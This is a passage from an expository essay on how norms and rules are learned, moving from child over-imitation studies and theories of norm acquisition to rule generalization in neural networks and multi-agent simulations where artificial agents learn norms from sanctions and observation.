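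Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) tested whether causal confusion, affiliation with the model, or norms best explained over-imitation, and their results favoured norms. In two later studies, Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children copied irrelevant actions more when they acted in the same context as the original demonstration, and criticised a puppet less for leaving the actions out in a different context. This resembles the daxing experiments, where the same move was a mistake only within the game. A child who thought that tapping the lid released the toy would have less reason to treat the two contexts differently.

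If children believe that a step is necessary for the reward, they should be willing to give something up to perform it. Keupp and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, found that preschoolers copied unnecessary actions less when copying meant losing something material, which suggests they knew the actions weren't needed. However, Lyons and colleagues report that children kept over-imitating even when they lost something by it, and take this as a sign that they can't help it. The kind of loss may matter, since losing time is different from losing something one wants to keep. Zhao (2023) notes that children lose very little by copying in almost all imitation studies, so there is little evidence on either side.

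Other results are harder to explain by norm learning. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and hadn't interacted with the person they copied. They had little reason to please anybody, and the paper argues that a fairly indiscriminate tendency to copy explains their behavior better than social motives do. But people can also follow what they take to be a norm when they think they are alone, so these results are stronger evidence against a wish to make a good impression than against norm learning.

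*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* combines the two kinds of explanation. In its experiment, 89 preschoolers saw one person behave badly and another help, and then watched one of them perform an unnecessary action. At first, the children copied both people equally. Once they knew of more than one way to do the task, they preferred to copy the helper. So children may start by copying whatever they see someone do on purpose, and become choosier when they realise they have an alternative.

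Peers can also make children less efficient. In *The influence of peers on the tendency of 3- and 4-year-old children*, children watched one peer do a task efficiently and another add irrelevant actions. They mostly left those actions out, whichever peer stayed in the room. After seeing more peers perform the irrelevant actions, they began to include them, but returned to the efficient method when the peers were absent. Asch's experiments produced the same kind of conformity. However, Evans (2018) found that four- to six-year-olds who copied the majority did not do so when the majority performed an irrelevant action.

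Over-imitation therefore supports more than one sense of the inclination. The children who protested when the puppet omitted the extra step treated it as something he could get wrong, which is again close to answerability. Those who added useless steps only in front of their peers were conforming. The contrast with apes is evidence for shared natural reactions, because human learners who have never met tend to go on similarly from the same demonstration.

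### Evolved, taught or inferred

These experiments describe what children do at certain ages, but psychologists disagree about why. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list theories that range from general reinforcement learning to mental adaptations specifically for norms. *Gadgets meet artefacts* (Pain, 2023) describes nativists as holding that the processes behind normative behaviour are specific to norms and genetically inherited. A nativist can point out that children enforce norms very early and without being asked, and that they infer a norm even from a stranger playing with rubbish.

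The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that genes supply much less. On her view, people inherit general learning processes that they share with many other species and use for many purposes. A toddler who gets a frown whenever she grabs food will grab less, for the same reason that a rat learns to avoid a lever that gives it a shock. People learn the processes that deal specifically with norms, such as thinking about an explicit rule, from other people. Each generation of parents and teachers passes on both the rules and the mental habits for understanding them. Heyes asks the same question about moral development in an earlier paper, *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2019).

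Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) reply that Heyes's starting kit is too sparse, because her general processes track how often people do things and what happens as a result, but not anyone's intentions or expectations. They prefer a "third way", with more built in than Heyes allows but less than nativists claim. The junk experiment seems to support them. The children saw each action once, with the same result, whether the stranger did it on purpose or by accident, so frequency and outcome alone wouldn't explain why they protested more when it was done on purpose. Heyes could answer that by the age of three, children have often heard "Oops!" and have learned that people don't want them to copy the action that came before it.

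These experiments probably can't settle where children's early norm enforcement comes from. A three-year-old in a German daycare centre has had three years of correction and encouragement, which could explain the behaviour. The contrast with apes has the same problem, because the children grew up among adults who reward copying and the apes did not. Comparing children whose parents teach and correct them to very different degrees would be more informative.

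A third explanation is that learners rationally infer norms from the examples they meet. The philosopher Shaun Nichols defends this view in *Rational Rules* (2021) and uses it to explain why people find it worse to cause harm than to allow it. He argues that the violations children hear about are nearly always things somebody did. These examples fit both a rule against causing harm and a broader rule that also forbids allowing it. But if the broader rule were in force, children would expect to hear about some cases of allowing harm too, so they infer the narrower rule.

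This reasoning depends on the size principle, which favours the narrower of two rules when both fit the examples. Suppose a shop has twenty regular customers who would find it hard to stand for an hour, including all five of its pregnant regulars. Four times, a newcomer sees the queue let one of the regulars go to the front, and each time it is a pregnant woman. If the rule covers only pregnant women, all four are certain to be pregnant. If it covers all twenty customers, and each is equally likely to come in, the chance that any one person let through is pregnant is 5/20, or 1/4, and the chance that all four are is (1/4)⁴, or 1/256. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 256 to 1. In general, if the narrow rule covers s cases and the broad rule covers S, then n examples favour the narrow one by (S/s)ⁿ to 1.

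The newcomer must also consider how plausible each rule seemed beforehand. If she had thought the broad rule 1,000 times more likely, she should still prefer it after four examples, but only by about 4 to 1. The calculation also assumes that the examples are a random sample of the cases the rule covers. If pregnant women shop in the morning and the other fifteen customers come in the afternoon, a newcomer who visits only in the morning learns almost nothing about which rule applies.

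Nichols's approach explains learning from several examples better than it explains the junk experiment. With only one example, the same two rules would differ in likelihood by just 4 to 1. The size principle also only compares candidate rules and doesn't establish that a rule exists. A careful learner would have noticed that the stranger was making things up as she went along, so her action was not a sample of what some norm permits. If the children did infer a norm, they must have started out strongly inclined to find one, and Nichols would need to draw on nativists or Heyes to explain where that inclination came from.

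The size principle doesn't remove underdetermination either. If the four examples involve four different women, they favour a narrower rule that lets only those women go to the front over the rule for all five pregnant customers by (5/4)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. A rule that covers the four women and the butcher's brother also has five cases, so the examples support it and the pregnancy rule equally. The newcomer ignores these alternatives because they strike her as absurd before she counts any cases. Another newcomer who found them natural could reason just as well from the same four examples and end up objecting when the fifth pregnant woman went to the front.

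## How a trained system goes beyond its examples

A network that learns from data is in much the same position as the newcomers in the queue. Many settings of its adjustable numbers fit the training examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, compare a language model's training data to the finite record of sums that a speaker can cite in answer to Kripke's sceptic. In their view, success on that data doesn't show that the model has learned the rule for further cases.

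### Why more sums don't help

Suppose a learner considers only two rules, plus and the sceptic's quus, and thinks plus 99 times as likely. It then sees sums in which both numbers are below 57. Bayes' theorem gives the odds it should hold afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the answers under plus ÷ probability of the answers under quus)

For the sum 12 + 30, both rules predict 42 with certainty, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 99 to 1. Another million such sums would not change the odds. They also stay the same if the teacher gets one answer in fifty wrong at random, because both rules then give each correct answer a probability of 49/50 and the ratio is still 1. A learner that began by thinking quus 99 times as likely would also keep its original odds.

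The size principle could help the newcomer in the shop, but it doesn't help here because the teacher chooses the sums and a rule only has to predict their answers.

A single larger sum, such as 68 + 57 = 125, would eliminate quus. But the learner may also have considered a rule that departs from addition only above a billion. If it had given plus a probability of 99 per cent and split the remaining 1 per cent evenly between the two rivals, eliminating quus would raise the odds for plus from 99:1 to 198:1. The odds would then stay there until the learner saw somebody add numbers above a billion.

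The learner's preference for plus must therefore come from its inductive bias. Training reaches some functions much more easily than others, which has a similar effect to odds like these, though nobody writes the odds into the network. The bias does for a network roughly what natural reactions do for people, though neither the bias nor the reactions make the next step correct. Like Wittgenstein's teacher, an engineer can rely on such a tendency without noticing it until an unusual case comes up.

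The comparison also fails in other ways. People share most of their reactions with their neighbours, whereas a network may share its bias only with networks of similar design, and sometimes with none. Engineers can also change a network's bias, while a teacher has to work with the reactions her pupils already have. Finally, the child in Ginsborg's example takes 42 to be appropriate after 40, but a network can have a strong bias without anything like this attitude.

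### Where a network's bias comes from

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small Transformers, the design behind most language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. They made the task ambiguous on purpose, so that two rules fitted all the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under the nesting rule, each closing bracket must also match an earlier opening bracket. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. The researchers left out of the training data strings like ")(", which satisfy only the counting rule.

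All the networks learned to label familiar kinds of string almost perfectly. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings like ")(". Some networks accepted nearly all of these and others rejected most of them, so they had apparently learned different rules from the same evidence. A third, smaller group accepted a string if its first bracket was an opening one. They couldn't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabeled half of the false ones.

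A network's design and training both affected which rule it learned. Networks with one layer of processing never learned the nesting rule. Those with two or three layers could learn either rule, though two layers favoured nesting more than three did. Weight decay, a part of training that keeps pulling a network's adjustable numbers towards zero, made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers but the nesting rule more common in those with two. If training picks the simplest rule that fits the examples, which rule is simplest seems to depend on these settings. The random seed, which sets a network's starting numbers, also had an effect, so two networks of the same design could learn different rules.

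Barman and colleagues deliberately changed the bias. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on sums of up to 20 digits and tested it on longer ones. One version gave the model extra information about each number's size and digits. Another used a scaffold called Abacus, which marks each digit's column but does not do the carrying.

| Version of the model | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
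|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Extra number information | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Abacus scaffold | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

The ordinary version got about three-quarters of the sums right at the lengths it had trained on, and none at longer lengths. With the columns marked, the model got a third of the 23- and 24-digit sums right, even though its training sums were no longer than the ordinary version's. The extra number information helped more than marking the columns at familiar lengths, but much less on the longest sums. A developer who tested only familiar lengths would therefore have chosen the version that generalizes less well to longer sums.

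### Learning what "wudsy" means

The bracket networks were trained from scratch. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, mostly written by people, before it learns a new task, so its bias might be closer to ours.

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested this with an experiment that other researchers had run on people. A learner sees a few objects of different shapes, colours and sizes, guesses which are "wudsy", and then finds out the answers. After 25 sets, it has seen about 75 objects. Of the 112 rules in the experiment, 34 needed only words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "circle or blue". Most of the other 78 compared an object with the rest of its set, as in "same colour as another object".

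On the last quarter of the objects, people averaged 93.2 per cent for the simpler rules and 79.2 per cent for the others. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 98.7 and 73.7 per cent, and Google's much smaller Gemma-7B scored 96.9 and 78.4. These models date from early 2024 or before, so the experiment is a poor guide to what current systems can do. It is more useful for comparing how people and models arrive at their answers.

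When the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rule as it went along, its labels agreed with the stated rule about 96 per cent of the time. But its final statement was equivalent to the true rule in only 44 per cent of cases for the simpler rules, and never for the others. It tended to string together descriptions of objects it had already seen. For "the unique object that is a blue circle", it offered "small blue circle", which fitted 98 per cent of the known answers but would fail on any set containing one large blue circle. People may do the same, but nobody knows, because the original experimenters couldn't get usable statements of the rules from their participants.

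Loo and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on people's answers, mistakes included. On new lists of objects, the tuned model accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, more than earlier models that had logical concepts built in. When they tuned Gemma on the correct answers instead, it learned the rules better but accounted for only 57.6 per cent of the variation. Even in a task this artificial, then, a model can get better at applying the rules and still match people's answers less closely. A developer who wants a model to extend examples as people do may have to train it for that.

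The resemblance carried over to 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the tuning, apparently because those rules combined familiar ingredients. For two further rules, about whether a shape had the majority or the minority colour, the tuning made almost no difference. Loo's team suspects that it mainly taught the model which of its existing concepts people were likely to use, which would amount to a change in its prior odds. (Fine-tuning doesn't always spread so sensibly, and narrow training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the examples never touched.)

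### What happens inside a network that adds

Researchers can sometimes work out how a network gets its answers by examining its internals. Much of the early work used modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, so 5 + 8 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. One team found that its networks placed the numbers on a circle and added their angles. Another team then found networks that averaged the two numbers' positions instead, and some that did both.

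McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of one method. It resembles finding a number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Similarly, each group of neurons supports a set of candidate answers, and the network outputs the number with the most support across the groups. They found this pattern in several kinds of network with one to four layers.

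That is encouraging for anyone who hopes different learners will settle on the same rule. But modular addition has unusually few possible cases. A 59-hour clock allows only 3,481 sums, and a researcher can check them all, so the task can't test whether a network would keep answering correctly over an unlimited range of new cases.

It is less clear how language models do ordinary addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes that they use a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to some feature of a sum, such as a pattern of digits in the result, and together they make the right answer likely. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) contrasts this with the view that models develop a structured procedure, closer to the way people add and carry, and describes several stages of processing in one Llama model.

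More recently, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions like "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round the circle in which it represents months. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from a month question into an unrelated sum, the model gave the copied total, or that total plus 100, over 60 per cent of the time. The model seems to use one mechanism for all these kinds of question, rather than a separate one for each.

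A model may also have more than one way of adding. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula for how accuracy falls as sums get longer. The formula worked for two models and failed completely for Google's Gemini Pro. When the researchers made Gemini Pro follow a set digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition", the formula worked for it too. They suggest that it normally switches between methods depending on length. The evidence is indirect because it comes only from the pattern of errors, but if they are right, Gemini Pro has no single procedure for addition.

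### An evaluation based on Kripke's sceptic

Barman and colleagues think that ordinary benchmarks can't show whether a model has acquired a rule, because a benchmark only adds another finite set of cases. They propose testing whether a model can form a general rule and keep applying it as the cases get larger.

In one test, a model reads a school maths problem about a woman who sells the eggs she doesn't eat or bake with, and writes a formula for her income. It must then use that formula to solve a problem with the same structure about ceramic blanks. Across 214 such pairs, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 91.6 and 90.2 per cent of the second problems directly, but 86.9 and 72.0 per cent when they had to use their own formulas. Changing the range of the numbers lowered the larger model's score to 43.5 per cent, and it often failed despite having written the right formula.

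Another test spelled out a procedure for adding two numbers column by column and asked for every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 out of 100 with 35-digit numbers. A model that had learned the rule but occasionally slipped would show a similar decline. If it got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right and was equally likely to slip at every column, it should get about 48 per cent of 35-digit sums right, since 0.9⁷ is roughly 0.48. Occasional slips explain Llama-3.1-70B's results less well. It fell from 82 per cent to zero, while a constant slip rate would have left it at about 25 per cent.

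Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but wrote out the procedure correctly for only 24 of them. In the other 66, it reached the answer that the procedure requires without following the procedure in its written steps. The steps a model writes can still affect how well it does. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of one model from three stages of its training, and reports that all three did better at addition when they continued from working that the final version had written.

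Kripke's sceptic doesn't predict any errors, although Barman's team says that accuracy on longer sums collapses "as the plus/quus problem predicts". The sceptic grants that the woman's answers have all been correct, and he would raise the same doubt about a model that had added perfectly up to 35 million digits. The new tests are finite too, so passing them wouldn't answer him. But a developer can use them to judge whether a particular model is likely to handle longer inputs than it has been given before. The ten models were modest by the standards of late 2026, however, so their scores are little evidence about the strongest systems.

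### Explicit, tacit and merely conforming

Whether a network that adds correctly knows the rule depends partly on what counts as knowing a rule. The philosopher Martin Davies distinguished three cases in 1990, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies them to language models. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores a statement of the rule and retrieves it when needed. It has tacit knowledge if it stores no statement, but a single internal structure is responsible for all the outputs that fall under the rule. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs match the rule but it has neither kind of knowledge.

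Changing a network's internal connections can distinguish tacit knowledge from mere conformity. Suppose a network completes several sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If it memorised each sentence separately, changing one connection will change one completion. If all the completions depend on one structure, changing that structure should change them all. Budding cites researchers who edited a language model so that it placed the tower in Berlin. The model then wrote that people pass the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower.

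Davies himself denied that networks of this general type could have tacit knowledge. The word "coffee" produces slightly different activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he saw nothing common to both that could set off the same process. Budding replies that language models represent similar meanings by similar patterns of activity, and that this similarity is enough, though she calls the evidence preliminary.

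Llama's 28 neurons look like a good candidate for tacit knowledge of addition, because the model uses them for questions that have little in common on the surface, and changing their results changes the answers predictably. The stray 100 complicates this interpretation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it answers questions about months. If so, its mechanism fits both "add" and "add, ignoring the hundreds" for those questions, and the interventions identify the structure but don't quite settle which rule it implements.

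An internal pattern can also predict that a network will follow a rule without causing it to do so. Li and colleagues found parts of their bracket networks that tracked where the nesting went wrong, and networks with such parts usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. Yet some of these parts worked against the rule. Those parts would help an engineer predict what the network will do, but they aren't tacit knowledge of the rule in Davies's sense. Even prediction is difficult in larger systems, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls detecting generalisation failures a significant challenge for current methods.

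### Which outputs are errors

Kripke's sceptic lets the woman cite anything in her mind, so he would presumably let an engineer cite every number in a network. An engineer who understands the mechanism can learn more than she could by watching behaviour, because she can predict the network's output for some sums that nobody has tried. She might find a hidden step that returns 5 whenever a number in the sum is 57 or more, but she would still need a reason to call that step a fault.

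Llama often gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October". Feucht's team took the activity from month questions the model had answered wrongly and copied it into ordinary sums. They found that the model had computed the right total (30, in this case) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases, it seems to have added correctly and then made a mistake converting the total to a month. The same network produced both steps, and nothing in its neurons marks the second as a mistake. We call it one because we know from the calendar that twenty months after October is June.

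The bracket networks make the problem even clearer. A network that counts will label ")(" true, and inspection may reveal that it counts. Li's team scored the networks by the nesting rule, which makes this label wrong. The training data had favoured neither nesting nor counting, so the rule was the team's choice. If they had chosen the counting rule, the same output from the same mechanism would have been correct. Millikan instead considers what made a mechanism succeed in the past. This network succeeded in training by counting, so on her view the label may not be an error.

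A system's own checks might supply a standard. A model might withdraw its answer to a sum after working it out a second way, like Jackman's man who takes back his answer of 28. An engineer could look for this tendency inside the model, and finding it would be some reason to treat the first answer as a mistake. The sceptic would then ask what makes the second answer better, as he does with people.

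When a norm is unstated, an engineer can check how a network extends it by asking the people who follow it. Suppose a network is trained on a year of decisions about who may go to the front of the cheese queue, and everyone who did so was both pregnant and a friend of the shopkeeper. If the engineer finds that the network relies on the friendship, she knows it will turn away a pregnant stranger. To find out whether that would be a mistake, she has to ask the people in the queue, because the year's record includes no pregnant strangers. Barman and colleagues make a related point about evaluation: an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a fixed record of past judgments.

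## Artificial agents that learn norms from sanctions and observation

When a network trains on a year of decisions made by people in the cheese queue, nobody in the queue reacts to what it does. Some researchers have put learning agents into simulated communities where other agents respond to their actions. Each learning agent has to work out what the group accepts, either from those responses or by watching how the others behave.

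### A classification that members enforce

Much of this work builds on a model of social order without a state from *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012). In the model, a seller deals separately with two buyers and can save money by cutting corners, sometimes at a buyer's expense. It takes a boycott by both buyers to stop him, so a buyer who has lost nothing must sometimes give up a purchase over the other's grievance. The buyers must also boycott over the same things, even though each has her own private view of what counts as cheating.

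They can agree on what to punish if an institution, such as the village elders or a merchants' guild, publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not. The buyer who has lost nothing then joins the boycott out of self-interest, because if she stayed out, the others would infer that joint punishment had broken down, and she would lose its protection.

Hadfield and Weingast describe law, so in their model an identifiable institution issues the classifications. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay applies the model to groups in which the classification is entirely implicit, and calls this kind of order "culture". A norm is then a shared classification of behaviour that members of the group enforce, and the enforcers must include third parties. When a man pushes into a queue, the woman behind him who shouts at him may only be defending her place, but someone further forward who shouts at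 him has lost nothing and is enforcing the classification.

On this account, compliance needs little explanation, because self-interested people avoid whatever the group reliably punishes. The harder problem is getting members to punish, and to punish the same things. The model gives an engineer something definite to build, but it doesn't establish that a group's classification is correct, so it doesn't answer Brandom's objection that sanctions can be mistaken.

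### Learning what the group punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents agents that learn what their group disapproves of and when to punish it. The agents move around a simple game world and can zap one another with a beam. One zap freezes an agent for 25 time steps and leaves a mark on it. A second zap before the mark fades removes the agent for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

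Every agent receives a record of every time one agent was close enough to zap another, including what the potential zapper saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a network that estimates, from a view of the scene, the probability that the group would disapprove. If agents usually zap grey neighbours and spare red ones, the classifier will give grey neighbours a high probability of disapproval.

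The agents also have a built-in motive to punish as the group does. An agent earns a bonus if it zaps when its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 50 per cent or more, and receives a penalty if it zaps when the probability is lower. It gets neither if it doesn't zap. Agents are not rewarded directly for good behaviour, but learn to comply because being zapped lowers their reward. They resemble Haugeland's conformists, who imitate their neighbours and censure deviation, except that the agents' built-in tendency to conform applies only to punishment.

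People may also have to learn how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that informal rules for enforcing norms vary substantially between societies, which suggests that newcomers can learn them.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested their agents in two games. In one, the agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of the total. They all do better if everyone plants the same colour, but half of them get twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating. In the other game, apples grow faster the more one kind of pollution outweighs a second kind, so the agents must agree on which kind to clean up, and some of them must do the cleaning.

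An agent takes the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and agents that have been eating instead tend to turn grey. This makes free-riders easy to spot.

The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. With the classifier and the bonus, one berry colour made up more than half of the total on average, and the groups earned more than groups of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped. In the pollution game, they also settled on one kind of pollution to clean and earned more. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how the agents used them.

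The norms began by chance early in training, when the agents acted more or less at random and some behaviour attracted more zaps. The classifiers learned this pattern, and the bonus then encouraged more zaps of the same kind, which strengthened the pattern. Some groups settled on blue berries in this way, though every agent preferred red or green.

Vinitsky's team changed parts of the design one at a time in the pollution game to find out which ones mattered. Groups whose agents learned only from the sanctions they had observed themselves did better than groups of ordinary agents, but worse than groups with a public record. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a punishment changes the behaviour of the agent that receives it, whereas a sanction also informs everyone who sees it or hears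 about it. Groups earned slightly less when the bonus and the penalty were smaller than the reward for eating an apple, which meant that an agent could sometimes profit from a zap the group would disapprove of.

More worryingly, the groups' earnings rose sharply and then fell when the classifiers were allowed to keep learning. In the main experiments, the team had stopped training them after 50 million steps. One possible reason for the fall is that once agents stop doing what the group punishes, the record contains no new examples of the punishment. The classifiers may then forget it, and the behaviour can return. Alternatively, stray zaps at cooperative agents may have taught the classifiers to recommend punishing cooperation. The team couldn't establish which explanation was right.

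Freezing the classifiers avoids the problem, but it also stops an agent from revising its view of what the group disapproves of. If the agent moved to a community where people queued differently, it would go on punishing by the standards of its old one. The classifier also takes only a single picture of the scene as input, so it can learn only norms whose violations are visible in that picture. It could learn that grey agents get zapped, but not that someone arriving at a Havana shop should ask who is last in the queue.

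### Rules that affect nobody's welfare

A group that plants only blue berries benefits from agreeing on a colour, but some norms seem to bring even less benefit. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule silly if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. A dress code is silly in this sense, unlike a speed limit. They stress that such rules can matter a great deal to the people who live by them.

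Their example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill, and keep the arrows warm in smoke when they aren't in storage. Ethnographers counted 402 arrows on nine foraging trips in one season, and the men used nine of them. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

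A machine that learned to make arrows by working out which steps help them fly would probably skip smoking the feathers, which would break the community's norms. Children who copy an adult's unnecessary steps might follow those norms better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can help a group by showing members how many of the others are willing to punish. In their model, each interaction involves a possible victim, a bystander and an outsider, who obeys the relevant rule only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 if he breaks it, but silly rules don't affect the victim's payoff. Members know all the rules but not how many punishers there are, and they can leave the group for good if they think there are too few.

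Each interaction, important or silly, reveals whether one more member is a punisher, but members risk a loss only in the important ones. The model adds silly interactions without removing any important ones. If punishers lose nothing by showing that they are willing to punish, more silly rules are always better, because members learn more about one another at no extra risk.

However, punishers usually lose something by signaling that they will punish. In simulated groups of 100 members where this loss was 0.02 per interaction, groups with a high proportion of silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the lowest proportion kept their members. If 95 per cent of interactions are silly, a punisher signals 20 times for every important interaction and loses 0.40 in total, when the victim has only 1 to gain or lose.

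When costs were much lower, groups with many silly rules coped better when members wrongly came to believe there were few punishers. They also broke up sooner when the number of punishers really had fallen too low. In both cases, members learned faster how many punishers there were.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found another benefit in agents that learn by trial and error. Their agents forage for berries, including one kind that is poisonous. The poison takes effect only after a delay, so agents have trouble connecting the harm with the berry. When other agents punish anyone who eats this kind, the penalty comes much sooner, and agents become better at avoiding it.

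The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This second taboo helped agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply, and it raised the group's overall returns. It gave agents more practice at enforcement, and what they learned also helped with the useful taboo. The gain appeared in the middle stages of learning, so it would presumably shrink once agents had mastered enforcement.

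In Köster's experiment, the designers specified by hand which berries were taboo, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out. The experiment is therefore evidence about how agents learn to enforce and obey a given norm, but not about how a group comes to have one.

Both studies suggest that an engineer shouldn't build a machine to ignore every rule that seems pointless. But they don't imply that groups benefit from silly rules in general. The benefit in the 2018 model depends on the rules imposing little burden, and Köster's result applies to agents that are still learning. The harm from banning something people badly wanted could easily outweigh the benefit of the practice.

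### Inferring norms from what others avoid

A first-time visitor to a market may learn a norm without seeing anybody punished, by considering why people pass up things they seem to want. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn this way. The agents collect apples in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples regrow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so the group needs somebody to clean it.

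The designers represent a norm as a function that takes everything an agent has done so far and returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Some norms are prohibitions, such as a ban on entering a square with apples in someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30 per cent polluted, an agent assigned as a cleaner has to clean it within 20 steps.

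A learner starts with a list of candidate norms and a low probability for each. It assumes that everyone else knows the group's norms and mostly obeys them while pursuing their own interests. After each observed action, it updates every candidate separately:

new probability of the norm ∝ old probability × probability of the action if the norm holds

("∝" means "is proportional to", so the learner also does the calculation for the case where the norm doesn't hold, and then scales the results to add up to 1.)

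To estimate how likely an action is, the learner calculates the value of each available action to somebody who accepts the norm. It then assigns an action of value Q a probability proportional to e^Q, where e is about 2.72. Suppose that taking a neighbour's apples has a value of 2 and walking past has a value of 0. Without a norm, the learner expects the agent to take the apples about 88 per cent of the time. If a norm lowers the value of taking them by 4, to −2, the learner expects the agent to walk past about 88 per cent of the time. Seeing the agent walk past is therefore evidence for the norm, because this is about 7 times as likely with the norm as without it.

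If the apples had been worth nothing to the agent, its walking past them would favour the same norm by only about 2 to 1. Restraint is better evidence of a norm when people give up something they want.

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents practise five norms from a list of 68. Within 300 steps it became confident of most of the five, whereas agents that learn by trial and error, without a model of the world, can need millions of steps. The two results aren't fully comparable, because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner started with a list containing the right norms and a reasonably accurate model of how the orchard worked.

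The learner did badly on one obligation, which required a farmer to pay the cleaner in apples. Its average confidence in this norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay it and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such norm existed. A person watching the chase might have guessed that the farmer was trying to pay a debt.

More often, the learner accepted too many norms. By the end it had identified 83 per cent of the five real norms on average, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four in thirteen. Some of the mistakes were near-duplicates, such as the same rule with a slightly different pollution threshold. Others came from regularities in the environment. For example, the learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, but the river hardly ever got that dirty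 because the cleaners kept cleaning it. Three-year-olds who protest after seeing a stranger play with rubbish seem to make a similar mistake, though probably for different reasons.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan then tested whether norms could persist as the agents practising them were replaced. They simulated six agents, two in each of three roles, and replaced each one at the end of its life with a novice that had little confidence in any norm. A ban on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but role-specific obligations didn't reliably persist even when agents lived for 600. A novice could learn its role's duties from only one other agent, whereas it could learn a general ban from five. Every 10 steps, agents also chose again which norms to obey among those they were only partly confident in, so they often abandoned a duty before completing it, which left novices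 with less to observe.

Norms also emerged among three learners who started with no confidence in any norm. Each occasionally tried out a norm it thought possible, the others took this as a sign that the norm existed, and all three eventually became confident of the same set. The learners wrongly assumed at the start that the others knew the norms, but acting on this assumption helped make it true. Many of the resulting norms were silly, probably because the agents were designed to dislike breaking any norm they believed in, useful or not. The agents in these experiments did not punish each other.

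### How much a sanction adds

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction would be evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to obey it. A simple calculation shows roughly how strong this evidence can be. A newcomer at a market stall wonders whether customers may pick up the tomatoes themselves. She puts the odds of a norm against it at 1 to 9, a probability of 0.10. She then watches three customers point at the tomatoes they want without touching them. Each would do this with probability 0.95 if there were a norm, and with probability 0.5 if there were not, perhaps to keep their hands clean.

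Each customer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9:

1/9 × 1.9³ ≈ 0.76

This is a probability of about 0.43. Then a customer picks up a tomato and a stranger tells him off. If this episode is 30 times likelier when there is a norm, the odds become

0.76 × 30 ≈ 23

and the probability rises to about 0.96. The episode alone, without the three earlier customers, would have taken her from 0.10 to about 0.77. It would take more than five further customers who kept their hands off to match it.

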